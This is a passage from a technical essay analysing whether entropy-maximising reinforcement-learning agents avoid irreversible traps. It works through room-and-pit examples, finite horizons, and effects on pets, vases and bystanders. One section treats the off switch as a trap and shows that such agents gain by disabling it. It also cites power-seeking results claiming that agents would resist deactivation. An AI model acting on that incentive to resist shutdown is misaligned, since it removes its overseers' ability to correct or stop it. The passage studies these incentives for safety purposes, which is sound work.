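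In their simplest example, an action is a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. From the good state, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its next action is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. From the bad state, every action gets −1. The good state is better for the task because an agent that acts precisely can get 1 instead of −1. But in the bad state, the agent can spread its actions over a range ten times as wide without losing reward, which adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats of entropy. With α = 1, this outweighs the difference of 2 in reward, so the best policy under the combined objective favours the bad state.

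Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment with continuous actions. By adding intermediate states, they can make the entropy-maximising policy at any chosen state follow any distribution over actions, without changing which policy is best for the task. They can even make it match the worst policy in the original environment. They call the construction an entropy bifurcation extension because, in each added state, one range of actions leads back to the original path and another leads to a dead end. More training would not fix the problem, because the result concerns the best policy under the combined objective.

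They then looked for the effect in simulated machines by comparing soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards action entropy, with PPO, their baseline without that objective. SAC did worse on a fast wheeled vehicle, a quadrotor and a small four-legged robot. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC favoured actions that took it further off course, while PPO braked and steered back. A modified SAC, which ignored entropy wherever it strongly distorted the value of actions, handled both the vehicle and the quadrotor better. But ordinary SAC outperformed PPO on three other tasks, including the hopping robot.

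The maximum occupancy principle has no task reward for entropy to outweigh, but a doomed state can still be attractive. In the four-action example with γ = 0.9, the fourth action could instead start a fall that lasts seven steps, with nine actions available at each step, before the agent dies. The fall is then worth ln 9 × (1 − 0.9⁷) / 0.1 = 11.5, while staying forever with only the three safe actions is worth 11.0. Under the best policy, the chance of jumping rises from 0.0017% to about 13% per step, so the agent jumps after about eight steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the same fall is worth only 14.9, compared with 109.9 for staying, and the agent almost never jumps. The fall would have to last at least 69 steps to be worth more than staying with the three safe actions.

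Whether the agent avoids a trap therefore depends on how much it can do on the way there, as well as once inside. An agent that looks further ahead will reject longer routes into a trap, but for any fixed discount factor, a route that is long and varied enough can still give it more discounted path entropy than staying out.

### Rewarding the states still to come

The maximum occupancy principle puts a low value on traps because it counts the agent's choices, so its caution does not automatically extend to agents that maximise state entropy. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, propose an objective that comes closer. At each step, it looks at the distribution q of states that the agent would visit from the next step on, with later visits discounted. The reward is

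−KL(q ‖ q*) = Σ q(s) [ln q*(s) − ln q(s)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and q* is a target distribution chosen by the designer. With a uniform target over n states, the reward is H(q) − ln n, the entropy of the states still to come minus a constant. The definition also allows other features of states and actions, but the uniform version over states is the relevant one here.

An agent in the pit will only visit the pit, so H(q) = 0. In the room-and-pit world, its reward is then −ln 100 = −4.605 per step, the lowest possible. An agent that never falls gets at most −0.010 per step, by covering the room evenly. Adding ln 100 to every reward makes the reward in the pit zero, as under the maximum occupancy principle, and does not change which policies are best over an endless run. The added constant would matter if the program ended the run when the agent fell and gave no reward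 afterwards, because without the constant, zero is better than the −0.010 per step for staying in the room.

This objective makes the agent much more careful than ordinary discounted across-run entropy does. Suppose γ = 0.99, the agent starts in a random room state, and it can move from any room state to any other in one step. To maximise discounted across-run entropy, it should spend a hundredth of its counted time in the pit, which requires a leak rate of about one in 10,000. Under the new objective, if the leak rate is the same in every room state, the best rate is about one in a million, and the agent spends only about a ten-thousandth of its counted time in the pit.

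The improvement is even larger when there are many traps. With 200 pits, an agent that maximises discounted across-run entropy would spend about 67% of its counted time in them, since they make up 200 of the 299 states. An agent that maximises the new objective would spend less than 2%. Across-run entropy rewards ending up in different pits on different runs, while the new objective rewards this only as long as the agent is still in the room and does not know which pit it will fall into. Once it has fallen, its future contains a single state, so it stops earning this reward.

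The agent is still much less cautious than under the maximum occupancy principle. In the four-action example, the chance of death fell exponentially as γ approached 1, because a fatal action added variety to only one choice. Here, a small chance of falling later adds variety to q at every step the agent spends in the room. Looking further ahead increases both this benefit and the loss from the trap. At γ = 0.999, the best leak rate is about one in ten million, so the agent still spends about a ten-thousandth of its counted time in the pit. Because the leak rate is never zero, an agent that runs forever eventually ends up in the pit.

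Bolland and colleagues prove a link between the two kinds of state coverage. If averaging q over the agent's discounted visits gives back the agent's overall distribution, then the average reward is a lower bound on the corresponding score for across-run entropy. In that case, a policy that achieves the maximum reward of zero is best under both objectives. No policy can achieve it in the room-and-pit world, because the agent would have to expect equal time in all 100 states from wherever it is, and once in the pit it can only expect to stay there.

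The experiments used agents trained to spread their time over positions in mazes of walls and passages. The new objective gave the most even coverage within single runs, but the across-run objective usually gave slightly more even coverage when runs were pooled. This fits the idea that the new reward discourages an agent from getting stuck in one part of the world, but the experiments did not test whether it avoids an irreversible fall, since the mazes had only walls and passages. Training also became unstable when γ was close to 1, where the calculated leak rate is lowest.

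## Why the best visitation distribution includes every reachable trap

An agent raises entropy fastest by spending a little time in a state it has never visited, even if that state is a trap. Under most versions of the state-entropy objective, the best policy therefore spends some of the time that counts toward the objective in every trap it can reach. The collapse argument's conclusion about the pit is consistent with this, but it depends on comparing only stationary policies over an infinite horizon.

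### What the first visit is worth

Suppose an agent spends a share d(a) of its time in state a and none in state b. It then moves a share ε, smaller than d(a), from a to b. Akshay and colleagues calculate the change in entropy and give a simple lower bound for it:

H(d′) − H(d) = ε log(d(a)/ε − 1) − d(a) log(1 − ε/d(a)) ≥ ε log(d(a)/ε)

They use this bound in a proof that keeping entropy low is computationally hard, but it is equally useful for an agent that maximises entropy. Suppose an agent spends 1/99 of its time in each state of the room, then moves a hundredth of one state's time to the pit. Its entropy rises by 0.00057 nats, of which the bound guarantees 0.00047. The gain is small, but the agent has moved only about one step in 10,000, so the bound guarantees log 100, or 4.6 nats, per unit of time moved. If the agent moved a hundredth as much time, the bound would guarantee 9.2 nats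 per unit, and this figure grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Entropy is the average of −log d(s), which measures how surprising it would be to find the agent in state s at a random moment. Extra time in a state adds the most entropy when the agent has hardly been there, and adds less as the agent returns. The first ten-thousandth of the agent's time in a state contributes 0.00092 nats. Once the state already has a hundredth of the time, another ten-thousandth contributes only 0.00036 nats.

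The inequality does not show that an agent can make such a transfer. An agent that steps into a trap cannot leave after spending a ten-thousandth of its time there. But an agent may be able to combine two policies, one that avoids the trap and one that doesn't.

### The general result

A visitation distribution is achievable if some permitted policy produces it. The achievable distributions form a convex set if every weighted average of two of them is also achievable.

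*Proposition.* Suppose the achievable distributions form a convex set. If some permitted policy spends a positive share of its counted time in a state, then so does any policy that maximises state entropy, even if the state is a trap.

*Proof.* Let d* have the highest entropy, and suppose that it gives no time to the pit, while some other achievable distribution d′ gives it a share p > 0. Mix in a little of d′:

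d_λ = (1 − λ)d* + λd′

The pit now contributes −λp log(λp) to the entropy, which is at least λp log(1/λ). The function −x log x is concave and never negative between 0 and 1, so the other states together contribute at least (1 − λ)H(d*). Therefore

H(d_λ) − H(d*) ≥ λ[p log(1/λ) − H(d*)]

The right-hand side is positive whenever λ is below exp(−H(d*)/p). For any such λ, the mixture has higher entropy than d*, so d* was not the best distribution.

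Mixing loses at most λH(d*) of entropy, which shrinks in proportion to λ. The gain shrinks more slowly because it has an extra factor of log(1/λ). Mixing in a small enough share of the other policy therefore raises the total entropy, no matter how badly that policy covers the rest of the world.

No finite penalty for time in the trap reduces the trap's share of the best distribution to zero. Suppose the designer subtracts c nats for each unit of time in the pit, and the agent can achieve any mixture of room and pit. The best share for the pit is then e^(−c) times the share of each room state. With c = 10, more than twice the highest entropy available, the pit's share is still about one part in 2.2 million.

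The inclusion of every reachable trap depends on the entropy function's infinite slope at zero, which some methods remove. Hazan and colleagues add a small constant σ inside the logarithm to make the function smooth for their algorithm. For a tolerance of 0.1 nats in a world of 100 states, their formula gives σ = 0.00005. With this σ, a penalty of about 6.3 nats would keep the agent out of the pit altogether.

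The proposition also gives no estimate of how much time the agent will spend in the trap. If the only policies that reach it spend 1% of their time there, and H(d*) is log 99, the proof guarantees an improvement only for λ below about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The best share of time in the trap may be far larger than that, but one has to calculate it for each world.

### Which objectives allow mixing

Under a discounted objective, the achievable distributions always form a convex set. Hazan and colleagues describe this set with linear constraints, which require the time in each state to equal the weight from starting there plus the discounted flow from other states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to stationary policies that never randomise. Stationary policies can also achieve every distribution between the corners. To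 achieve a target distribution d, the agent takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s).

The finite-horizon set is also convex. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) states the standard result that the achievable probabilities of each state and action at each time form a polyhedron. Averaging them over the T steps preserves convexity. The agent may need to keep track of time to achieve some of these distributions. The proposition therefore covers both discounted and finite-horizon agents, though how long they wait before entering a trap depends on γ or T.

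With an infinite horizon, the answer depends on which policies the designer permits. If the agent may choose one of several policies at random at the start and follow it forever, its visitation distribution is the average of those policies' distributions, weighted by the probability of choosing each. The set of achievable distributions is therefore convex. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm returns a random mixture of this kind.

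If the designer permits only stationary policies, the set of achievable visitation distributions may not be convex. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose where to stay, then on average it spends half its time staying in one state, half staying in the other and none switching. No stationary policy does this exactly, but one that switches very rarely can come arbitrarily close. The paper proves that stationary policies miss only some points on the boundary of the convex set when the world is weakly communicating. A world is weakly communicating if some policy lets the agent move between any two states, apart from states that it eventually abandons under every policy.

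A world with traps is not weakly communicating if the agent can stay out of them, and Yu and colleagues warn that their result may fail in such worlds. It does fail in the room-and-pit world, where the best across-run entropy for a stationary policy is log 99. A lottery reaches log 100, and no sequence of stationary policies approaches that value.

The rule d(s, a)/d(s) fails to turn the lottery into an equivalent stationary policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule works for long-run distributions in a unichain world, where the agent ends up in the same recurrent set from any start. In the room-and-pit world, the lottery takes the fatal action only on the first step, which has a long-run share of zero. The rule therefore gives that action a probability of zero, and the agent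 never enters the pit.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, permit policies that change with time in such worlds because a stationary one may miss the optimum. To run a lottery in the room-and-pit world, the agent needs to track time only enough to know whether it is on its first step.

### One run in a hundred

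Suppose an agent steps into the pit at the start of one run in 100 and stays in the room on all the others, covering it evenly. Averaged over runs, each of the 100 states gets 0.01 of the visits, so the across-run entropy is log 100 = 4.605 nats. This is the maximum for 100 states, and it is higher than the 4.595 nats of an agent that covers the room evenly on every run.

Over the same infinite horizon, an agent that risks entering the trap at every step eventually gets trapped, and its entropy falls to zero. An agent that chooses at random, only on the first step, whether to enter the trap has a 1% chance of entering it and otherwise avoids it forever.

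The calculation extends to any number of regions that the agent can enter at the start but never leave. If a fraction q_i of runs go to region i, and the agent's long-run distribution there has an effective number of states N_i, the across-run entropy is

H = Σ q_i log N_i − Σ q_i log q_i

State entropy is highest when runs are randomly assigned to regions in proportion to N_i, each region's effective number of states. The effective numbers then add up, so a room with 99 effective states and a pit with one give a total of 100.

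### Nine hundred pits

If the pit is replaced with 900 separate ones, all within one step of the starting point, the world has 999 states, and the best across-run policy gives each an equal share. The agent therefore goes into a pit on 900 of 999 runs, or about 90%. The table gives the best policy for different numbers of pits. The last column is that policy's average within-run entropy, which would be 4.595 nats if the agent always stayed in the room.

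| Pits | Best across-run entropy (nats) | Runs that end in a pit | Average within-run entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.605 | 1% | 4.549 |
| 10 | 4.691 | 9% | 4.174 |
| 99 | 5.288 | 50% | 2.298 |
| 900 | 6.907 | 90% | 0.455 |

As with 200 pits, requiring a stationary policy does not protect the agent, because if it falls into each of the 900 pits at the same rate, its across-run entropy is log 900 = 6.80 nats.

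An agent that maximises within-run entropy on this clock avoids all 900 pits. Any run that ends in a pit has entropy 0, and any other run has entropy at most log 99. If a fraction q of runs end in pits, the average entropy is at most (1 − q) log 99, which is highest at q = 0. This bound holds for every policy, including those that randomise or use memory.

The proof of the general result fails for within-run entropy because choosing randomly between two policies scores exactly the weighted average of their scores. The λ log(1/λ) bonus came from pooling their runs before computing the entropy. Without pooling, giving a worse policy some probability only lowers the average.

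A robot that can break down anywhere has as many traps as places to break down, so nine hundred traps is less contrived than it may sound. A similar problem arises even when the state records only position, as in the 51 × 51 grid of *SEMDICE*. Over an infinite horizon, a robot that walked to a random cell and broke down there could have an across-run entropy of log 2,601, or 7.86 nats, the same as a robot that toured the grid forever. The broken robot's within-run entropy, however, would be 0.

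### How many runs the designer pools

Santos and colleagues work out when within-run and across-run entropy differ. In a unichain environment with an infinite horizon, the two are equal because every run of a stationary policy has the same long-run visit frequencies. With an infinite horizon, they can differ only when different runs may end up in different recurrent sets, as they can when there are several traps. Under a discounted objective, they can differ even in a unichain environment, because early steps still count toward the visit distribution.

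One check used a world in which the first move leads to one of two traps. For a policy that chose between them at random, the gap remained as the discount factor approached one. Adding a small chance of jumping from any state to any other made the gap disappear in the long-run limit. The two states were no longer traps, because the agent could jump out of them.

As the two-room example showed, the choice also matters without traps if runs are short. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares policies on a six-step exploration task, where only the best policy for single runs spread the agent's visits evenly in every run.

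Between one run and infinitely many, a designer can pool a batch of K runs and take the entropy of the batch. Suppose that each run is endless and that one of the K goes into a pit while the others cover the room. The pooled entropy is

(1 − 1/K) log 99 − (1/K) log(1/K) − (1 − 1/K) log(1 − 1/K)

This exceeds log 99 only if K is at least 37. With 36 runs or fewer, the agent does best to avoid every pit, whether there is one or 900, but with more runs it gains by entering pits on a small fraction of them. For a room of n states, the threshold is about n/e, so pooling many runs is less dangerous when the safe region is large.

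### An agent that picks a trap at random

In the example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent must choose between TEST, which leads to one of two traps depending on a hidden bit θ, and RANDOM, which leads to either trap with equal probability. Every best policy chooses RANDOM, and the proof is short.

If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, the discounted shares of time are

- the start state: 1 − γ
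- the trap that TEST leads to: γ(1 + p)/2
- the other trap: γ(1 − p)/2

Write h(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u) for the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities u and 1 − u. The across-run entropy is then

H = h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

The first term does not depend on the policy. In the second term, h is highest when its argument is ½, which requires p = 0. So for every discount factor between 0 and 1, the best policies are exactly those that choose RANDOM.

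A policy that always chooses TEST spends no time in one of the two traps, even though the agent could reach that trap by choosing RANDOM. This alone is enough for the general result to rule the policy out. Within-run entropy is h(γ) for both actions, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Viteri and colleagues are mainly interested in what the agent learns. An agent that chooses RANDOM can only guess θ, however long it collects data. Their conclusion holds only if the designer calculates the entropy separately for each value of θ. If the designer instead averaged the visits over both values, weighted equally, the two traps would get equal shares under every policy, so all policies would have the same entropy.

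Now suppose a third action leads to a room of 99 states that the agent can cover evenly forever. Over an infinite horizon, by the rule for separate regions, the agent maximizes entropy by choosing at random so that 99 out of 101 runs go to the room and two go into the traps. Adding the room therefore lowers the chance of ending in a trap from 100% to about 2%.

### How much a trap is worth

A defender of inbuilt caution can reply that a single pit adds almost no entropy. Leaving out one of 100 states lowers the maximum from log 100 to log 99, a difference of about 0.01 nats, and learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum. Hazan and colleagues guarantee only that their policy comes within a chosen tolerance of the maximum. If that tolerance is more than about 0.01 nats, a policy that never enters the pit can meet the guarantee.

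But the same tolerance permits a policy that enters the pit more often than the best one does. Entering on 2.7% of runs gives the same across-run entropy as never entering, so an agent that falls short by 0.01 nats might do either. The objective barely distinguishes between the two, so the agent's behavior will depend on its training. The entropy gained by entering is also unrelated to the damage done. If a company ran 10,000 robots on the exactly optimal policy, about 100 would end up in the pit.

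The reply gets weaker as the number of traps grows relative to the size of the room. With m pits and a room of n states, avoiding every pit lowers the maximum entropy by log(1 + m/n) nats. That is 0.41 nats for two states and one pit, but 2.31 nats for 99 states and 900 pits, which is more than any reasonable tolerance. An agent within 0.01 nats of the best policy in that second world would end up in a pit on at least 85% of runs.

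It also fails if the designer replaces entropy with a measure that penalizes neglect of a state more heavily. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, study a family of such measures. Under these measures, the value of spending a little more time in a state is (μ/d)^ρ, where d is the share of time the agent spends there, μ is the state's importance weight, and ρ is at least 1. The paper uses state-action pairs instead of states, but the formula is the same. As ρ grows, the agent concentrates on the most neglected states.

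If an agent spends a millionth of its time in one state and a hundredth in another, a little more time in the rarer state raises entropy about 3.6 times as much as the same time in the other. With equal weights, the ratio is 10,000 at ρ = 1 and 100 million at ρ = 2. At both values, an unvisited state makes the total score minus infinity, so an agent that never visits the pit can't come within any finite tolerance of the best score. Hazan and colleagues also suggest an objective equivalent to the case ρ = 1 with equal weights, and note that it may encourage even coverage more strongly than entropy does.

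Gu and colleagues assume that every stationary policy keeps returning the agent to all parts of the world, so their setting contains no traps. In the room-and-pit world with no time limit, an agent that maximised one of these measures across runs would have to enter the pit in some of them. If the designer scored each run separately, every policy would score minus infinity, and the objective would be as uninformative as Tarbouriech and Lazaric's loss is there.

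## Whether the caution protects anyone but the agent

On a third view, entropy can keep an agent out of traps but benefits no one else. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote credit the maximum occupancy principle with "life-preserving behaviors", and the life preserved is the agent's own. If this view is right, the agent's reason for avoiding a pit is also a reason to resist shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to leave other people's belongings intact.

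### The off switch as a pit

If operators switch an agent off for good, it stays in one state, so shutdown is an absorbing state. Renaming the pit "off" is enough to model this in the room-and-pit world. Suppose the operators switch the agent off with probability 0.001 at each step, unless it disables the switch. An agent that leaves the switch alone will eventually be switched off, so its long-run state entropy is 0, while one that disables the switch on its first move, before the operators can act, can reach 4.595 nats.

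Path entropy creates the same incentive. With four actions in every state, γ = 0.99 and no choices after shutdown, the risk of shutdown lowers the value of roaming from 138.6 to 126.1. The agent would gain by disabling the switch even if it first had to take eight steps with no choice of action.

How strongly a maximum state-entropy agent resists shutdown depends on how its designer measures entropy. Under within-run entropy, the agent always disables the switch if it can. Under across-run entropy, the best policy accepts shutdown in about one run in 100, as it did with the pit. If the state description also records where the agent stopped, there are 99 different "off" states, and the best policy accepts shutdown in about half of all runs. Within-run entropy protects the agent from pits most reliably, and for the same reason it gives the agent the strongest incentive to resist shutdown.

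### Positive and negative rewards

Whether an agent avoids death can depend on the sign of its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises expected discounted reward. They define death as the point when the environment stops sending observations and rewards. Under this definition, the agent behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0 at every step.

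An action that leads to certain death is worth 0. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, that action is worth more than death, so the agent stays alive. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, and the agent chooses death. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, because it lowers the value of living but leaves the value of death at 0. In an endless run without death, subtracting a constant would lower the value of every policy equally and wouldn't change which one is best.

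Path entropy favours self-preservation when actions are discrete, because its rewards are then never negative and death is worth 0 if it leaves only one action. The maximum occupancy agent still takes a fatal action occasionally, whereas the agent in Martin and colleagues' theorem never chooses certain death if it has a better option.

With continuous actions, even the sign of the entropy depends on the units. If an action is a number between −1 and 1, its entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the designer rescales the commands to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, without changing the machine or its possible movements, the maximum is ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Every step the agent survives then lowers its total reward, so if death is still worth 0, the agent has a reason to die early.

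A designer could use this effect to make an agent accept shutdown. With four actions per state, subtracting 2 nats from the reward at every step the agent survives would make the value of staying alive negative. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose a safeguard of this kind, in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

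But subtracting a constant large enough to stop the agent from avoiding the off switch would also stop it from avoiding the pit. For the agent to accept shutdown and still avoid the pit, the two need different rewards. That amounts to a separate safety rule, which the entropy objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Shutdown under most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reach a similar conclusion about shutdown for agents with ordinary rewards. They treat terminal states as absorbing states and test how often ending up in one is optimal by shuffling a set of rewards among the states in every possible way. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour any given terminal state.

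The margin can be much larger. Suppose an agent in the room-and-pit world can also stand still in any state. Its best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there, and the pit has the highest reward in only one shuffle in 100. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can end up in thousands of others. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

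They add that they do not yet understand formally when such agents would also take power from others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may avoid shutdown without seeking to disempower anyone. Thorstad also argues that a result about most shuffles of an agent's rewards gives little information about what an agent with particular rewards will do.

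The theorem does not apply to state entropy. Turner and colleagues' agents add up fixed rewards attached to states, so in the example above the best policy is to stand still forever, which gives a long-run state entropy of 0. Entropy attaches no fixed reward to any state, and relabelling the states leaves it unchanged, so shuffling them produces no different objectives to count. Any argument that a maximum state-entropy agent resists shutdown has to be based on the entropy objective itself.

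Thorstad's main counterexample works even better against an entropy maximiser. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the Dreamland states about equally, but he argues that this reply undermines the counting argument. The reply doesn't apply to a maximum state-entropy agent, because its objective counts every state separately, however alike they are. If Dreamland has 1,000 states that the agent can cover evenly, its long-run entropy there is 6.91 nats, compared with 4.595 in the room. Designers could therefore make shutdown attractive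 by letting a counter run through 1,000 values after the agent stops, if the state includes the counter.

### A fall and a broken vase

Consider a robot that can occupy 99 positions in a house. It could drive down the cellar stairs and get stuck, or knock over a vase that its owner loves. Both acts are irreversible. Let X be the robot's position and C the condition of everything else in its state description. The state entropy then splits into two parts:

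H(X, C) = H(X) + H(C | X)

The second term is the entropy that remains in C once the robot's position is known, averaged over positions. If the robot gets stuck in the cellar and nothing else changes, its long-run entropy falls from log 99 to 0. If it breaks the vase, it can still move around as before, so H(X) stays at log 99. The vase adds nothing to the second term if it stays intact or stays broken forever, so breaking it doesn't change the long-run entropy. In a run of finite length, breaking the vase partway through raises the entropy, because the robot then visits states with the vase intact and states with it broken.

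The formula does not include the vase's value to its owner. If the fragments blocked one of the 99 positions, the robot would lose log 99 − log 98, or 0.010 nats, of entropy, the same as if a worthless box blocked that position. An owner who would switch the robot off for breaking things gives it a stronger reason to be careful, but only if the owner would notice and the robot cannot disable the switch.

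Turner and colleagues are more optimistic about vases, suggesting that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking one immediately because doing so strictly reduces the available options. But the robot may still break it later. With 99 positions and a vase that is either intact or broken, there are 198 states. If the robot can stand still in any of them, then in half of all shuffles of the rewards among the states, the highest reward belongs to a state with a broken vase. In those cases, the robot has to break the vase eventually to maximise its long-run average reward.

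### A pet and a fence

Defenders of inbuilt caution can reply that other beings, unlike vases, move, so the agent has a reason to protect their freedom if a designer includes their positions in the state. The best evidence is the pet experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. The agent left the fence open almost all the time when β, the weight on unpredictable transitions, was 1.

The arena has 5 × 5 cells, with the lever in one corner. When closed, the fence blocks the middle column for the pet but not for the agent. The state records both positions and whether the fence is open, which gives 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 states. The researchers also ran 70 simulations of 2,000 steps for each value of β they tried between 0 and 1. The agent left the fence open for longer as β rose.

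The pet's next move has an average entropy of about 1.95 nats in the open arena and 1.67 when the fence confines it to two columns. An agent with β = 1 therefore loses about 0.28 nats per step by closing the fence. It gains only the variety of using the lever more often, which it can do only in the corner. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the agent as giving up some freedom of action for its pet and thus becoming more "altruistic".

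The agent gives up little by freeing the pet, because the fence stays open once the agent has opened it. If the agent had to stand on the lever to keep the fence open, it would lose all its own choices, which contribute about 1.95 nats per step if it would otherwise move at random, and gain only 0.28, so it would leave the pet confined.

The result also depends on rewarding unpredictable transitions, and a maximum state-entropy agent in the same arena would behave differently. The arena has 625 states with the fence open, and 500 with it closed and the pet on one side or the other. To cover them all evenly, the agent would keep the fence closed a little under half the time. It would still have a reason to prevent the pet from permanently losing its freedom, since a pet that can never move again contributes no entropy, but it would also have a reason to confine the pet regularly.

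Neither kind of entropy measures what the pet wants. If the pet preferred to sleep in one corner, the agent would gain by chasing it around. Under transition entropy, a pet that walked the same circuit every day would add nothing, whether it was free or not. A machine that displayed one of nine symbols at random would add ln 9 (2.20) nats per step, more than the free pet adds. If the machine ran only while the fence was closed, an agent with β = 1 would close the fence.

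### Counting other people's options directly

A designer can avoid some of these problems by rewarding the agent only for someone else's freedom. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, can reach. They warn that a helper that simply maximises the entropy of the shared state will also increase the variety of its own states. To prevent this, they subtract the entropy of the helper's actions:

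H(S | A) = H(S, A) − H(A)

Here S is the state n steps ahead and A is the helper's sequence of actions until then. In one test world, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch, and the leader must go through it to reach an apple. An agent that maximised its own state entropy would have a reason to walk away from the switch. Across three environments, the helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

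Even this objective may not protect the vase. One of the measures counts every state the leader has some chance of reaching. If the leader could break the vase but not repair it, the helper would halve that count by breaking it. The entropy version weights states by how likely the leader is to reach them, so if the leader would almost never break the vase, the helper barely lowers the leader's score by breaking it.

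Helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one simulated user's empowerment in grid worlds with movable boxes and a bystander. Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states. It is high when knowing what the person did helps to predict what happens, so a machine that displays random symbols does not increase it. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Sometimes the bystander could still move around but had less influence over what happened next.

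Other researchers make the power of people in general the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and takes into account what people know about the AI's behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an aggregate measure meant to distribute power fairly across people and over time. It reports that this measure gives the AI an incentive to offer people many options without overwhelming them, though other incentives it creates may be less desirable. Under both objectives, the AI's own freedom of movement matters only as a means to increase human power.

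## Finite horizons and discounting

An agent that maximizes state entropy over a fixed number of steps loses nothing by getting stuck after the last one. The long-run proposition, under which any repeated risk of falling into the pit brings state entropy down to zero, applies only to agents with an infinite horizon. Researchers often train agents on finite horizons; Mutti and colleagues, for example, used 400 to 1,200 steps.

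Suppose an agent in the room-and-pit world starts in a random room state, can move from any room state to any other in one step, and spends equal time in each of them. This is an idealisation, because most environments have corners that take time to reach. The rule for dividing runs between separate regions also applies to shares of counted time, so if the agent's time in the room amounts to N effective states, the best share for the pit is 1/(N + 1), or 1% for N = 99 and 2% for N = 49. Less even coverage of the room lowers N, which makes the pit more attractive.

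### The last ten steps

With a horizon of T = 1,000, the agent can visit each of the 99 room states ten times, which takes 990 steps, and spend the last ten steps in the pit. It then spends 1% of its time in each of the 100 states, so its state entropy is log 100, the maximum. The most it could reach by staying out of the pit is log 99.

The agent can do this in every run, so the plan also maximises within-run entropy. Any plan that does as well must also end in the pit, because a run has an entropy of log 100 only if it includes exactly ten steps there, and since the agent cannot leave, they have to be the last ten. An agent that maximises within-run entropy therefore ends every 1,000-step run in a pit, although it would stay out of every pit in runs that never end.

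A longer horizon only delays the agent's entry into the pit. With n room states, entropy is highest when the agent spends 1/(n + 1) of its time in the pit, whatever the horizon T, so it spends its last T/(n + 1) steps there. With 99 room states and a horizon of a million steps, it enters after 990,000 steps and stays for 10,000. The incentive to enter disappears only when T is 99 or less, because the agent can then visit a different room state at every step and gains nothing from the pit.

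Control theorists call a similar pattern the turnpike property. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, describe plans that move to the best steady state, stay near it for most of the time and may leave it near the end. In their fishery example, the best plan holds the fish at a constant density for a while, then switches to the maximum fishing rate at the end because the objective leaves out catches lost afterwards. The time such a plan spends away from the steady state has a limit that doesn't depend on the horizon, so it is a negligible share of a long run. The entropy maximiser, by contrast, always spends 1% of the horizon in the pit.

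### Agents that cannot see the clock

The agent has to know how many steps remain to time its fall into a trap. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 for every further step. An agent that sees the remaining time learns to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot see the time does best to stay put if the run has three or more steps.

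An agent that maximises within-run entropy in the room-and-pit world behaves the same way. If it follows a stationary policy, it acts the same in a given state at step 10 as at step 990, so any small chance of entering the pit makes it fall at a random moment. Averaged over all possible moments, a fall changes the entropy of the run by (1 − log n)/2, a loss of 1.80 nats for n = 99. Such an agent therefore never enters the pit. Mutti and colleagues showed that agents generally need memory to get the highest within-run entropy. Here, memory lets the agent gain 0.01 nats by entering the pit at the end of every run, which leaves it trapped.

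Under across-run entropy, the best stationary policy leaks slightly. At T = 1,000, its leak rate is about 0.00002 per step. On average, runs spend 1% of the counted time in the pit, and about 2% of them are stuck there by the end.

Tiapkin and colleagues take the entropy of the distribution across runs at each step and add up the results. Applied to states alone, this sum is highest when 1% of runs are in the pit at every step after the start. Since runs in the pit stay there, the best policy sends 1% of them in on the first move and none later. However long the run, 99% of these agents are still free at the deadline, unlike the within-run agent with a clock.

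### The leak rate under discounting

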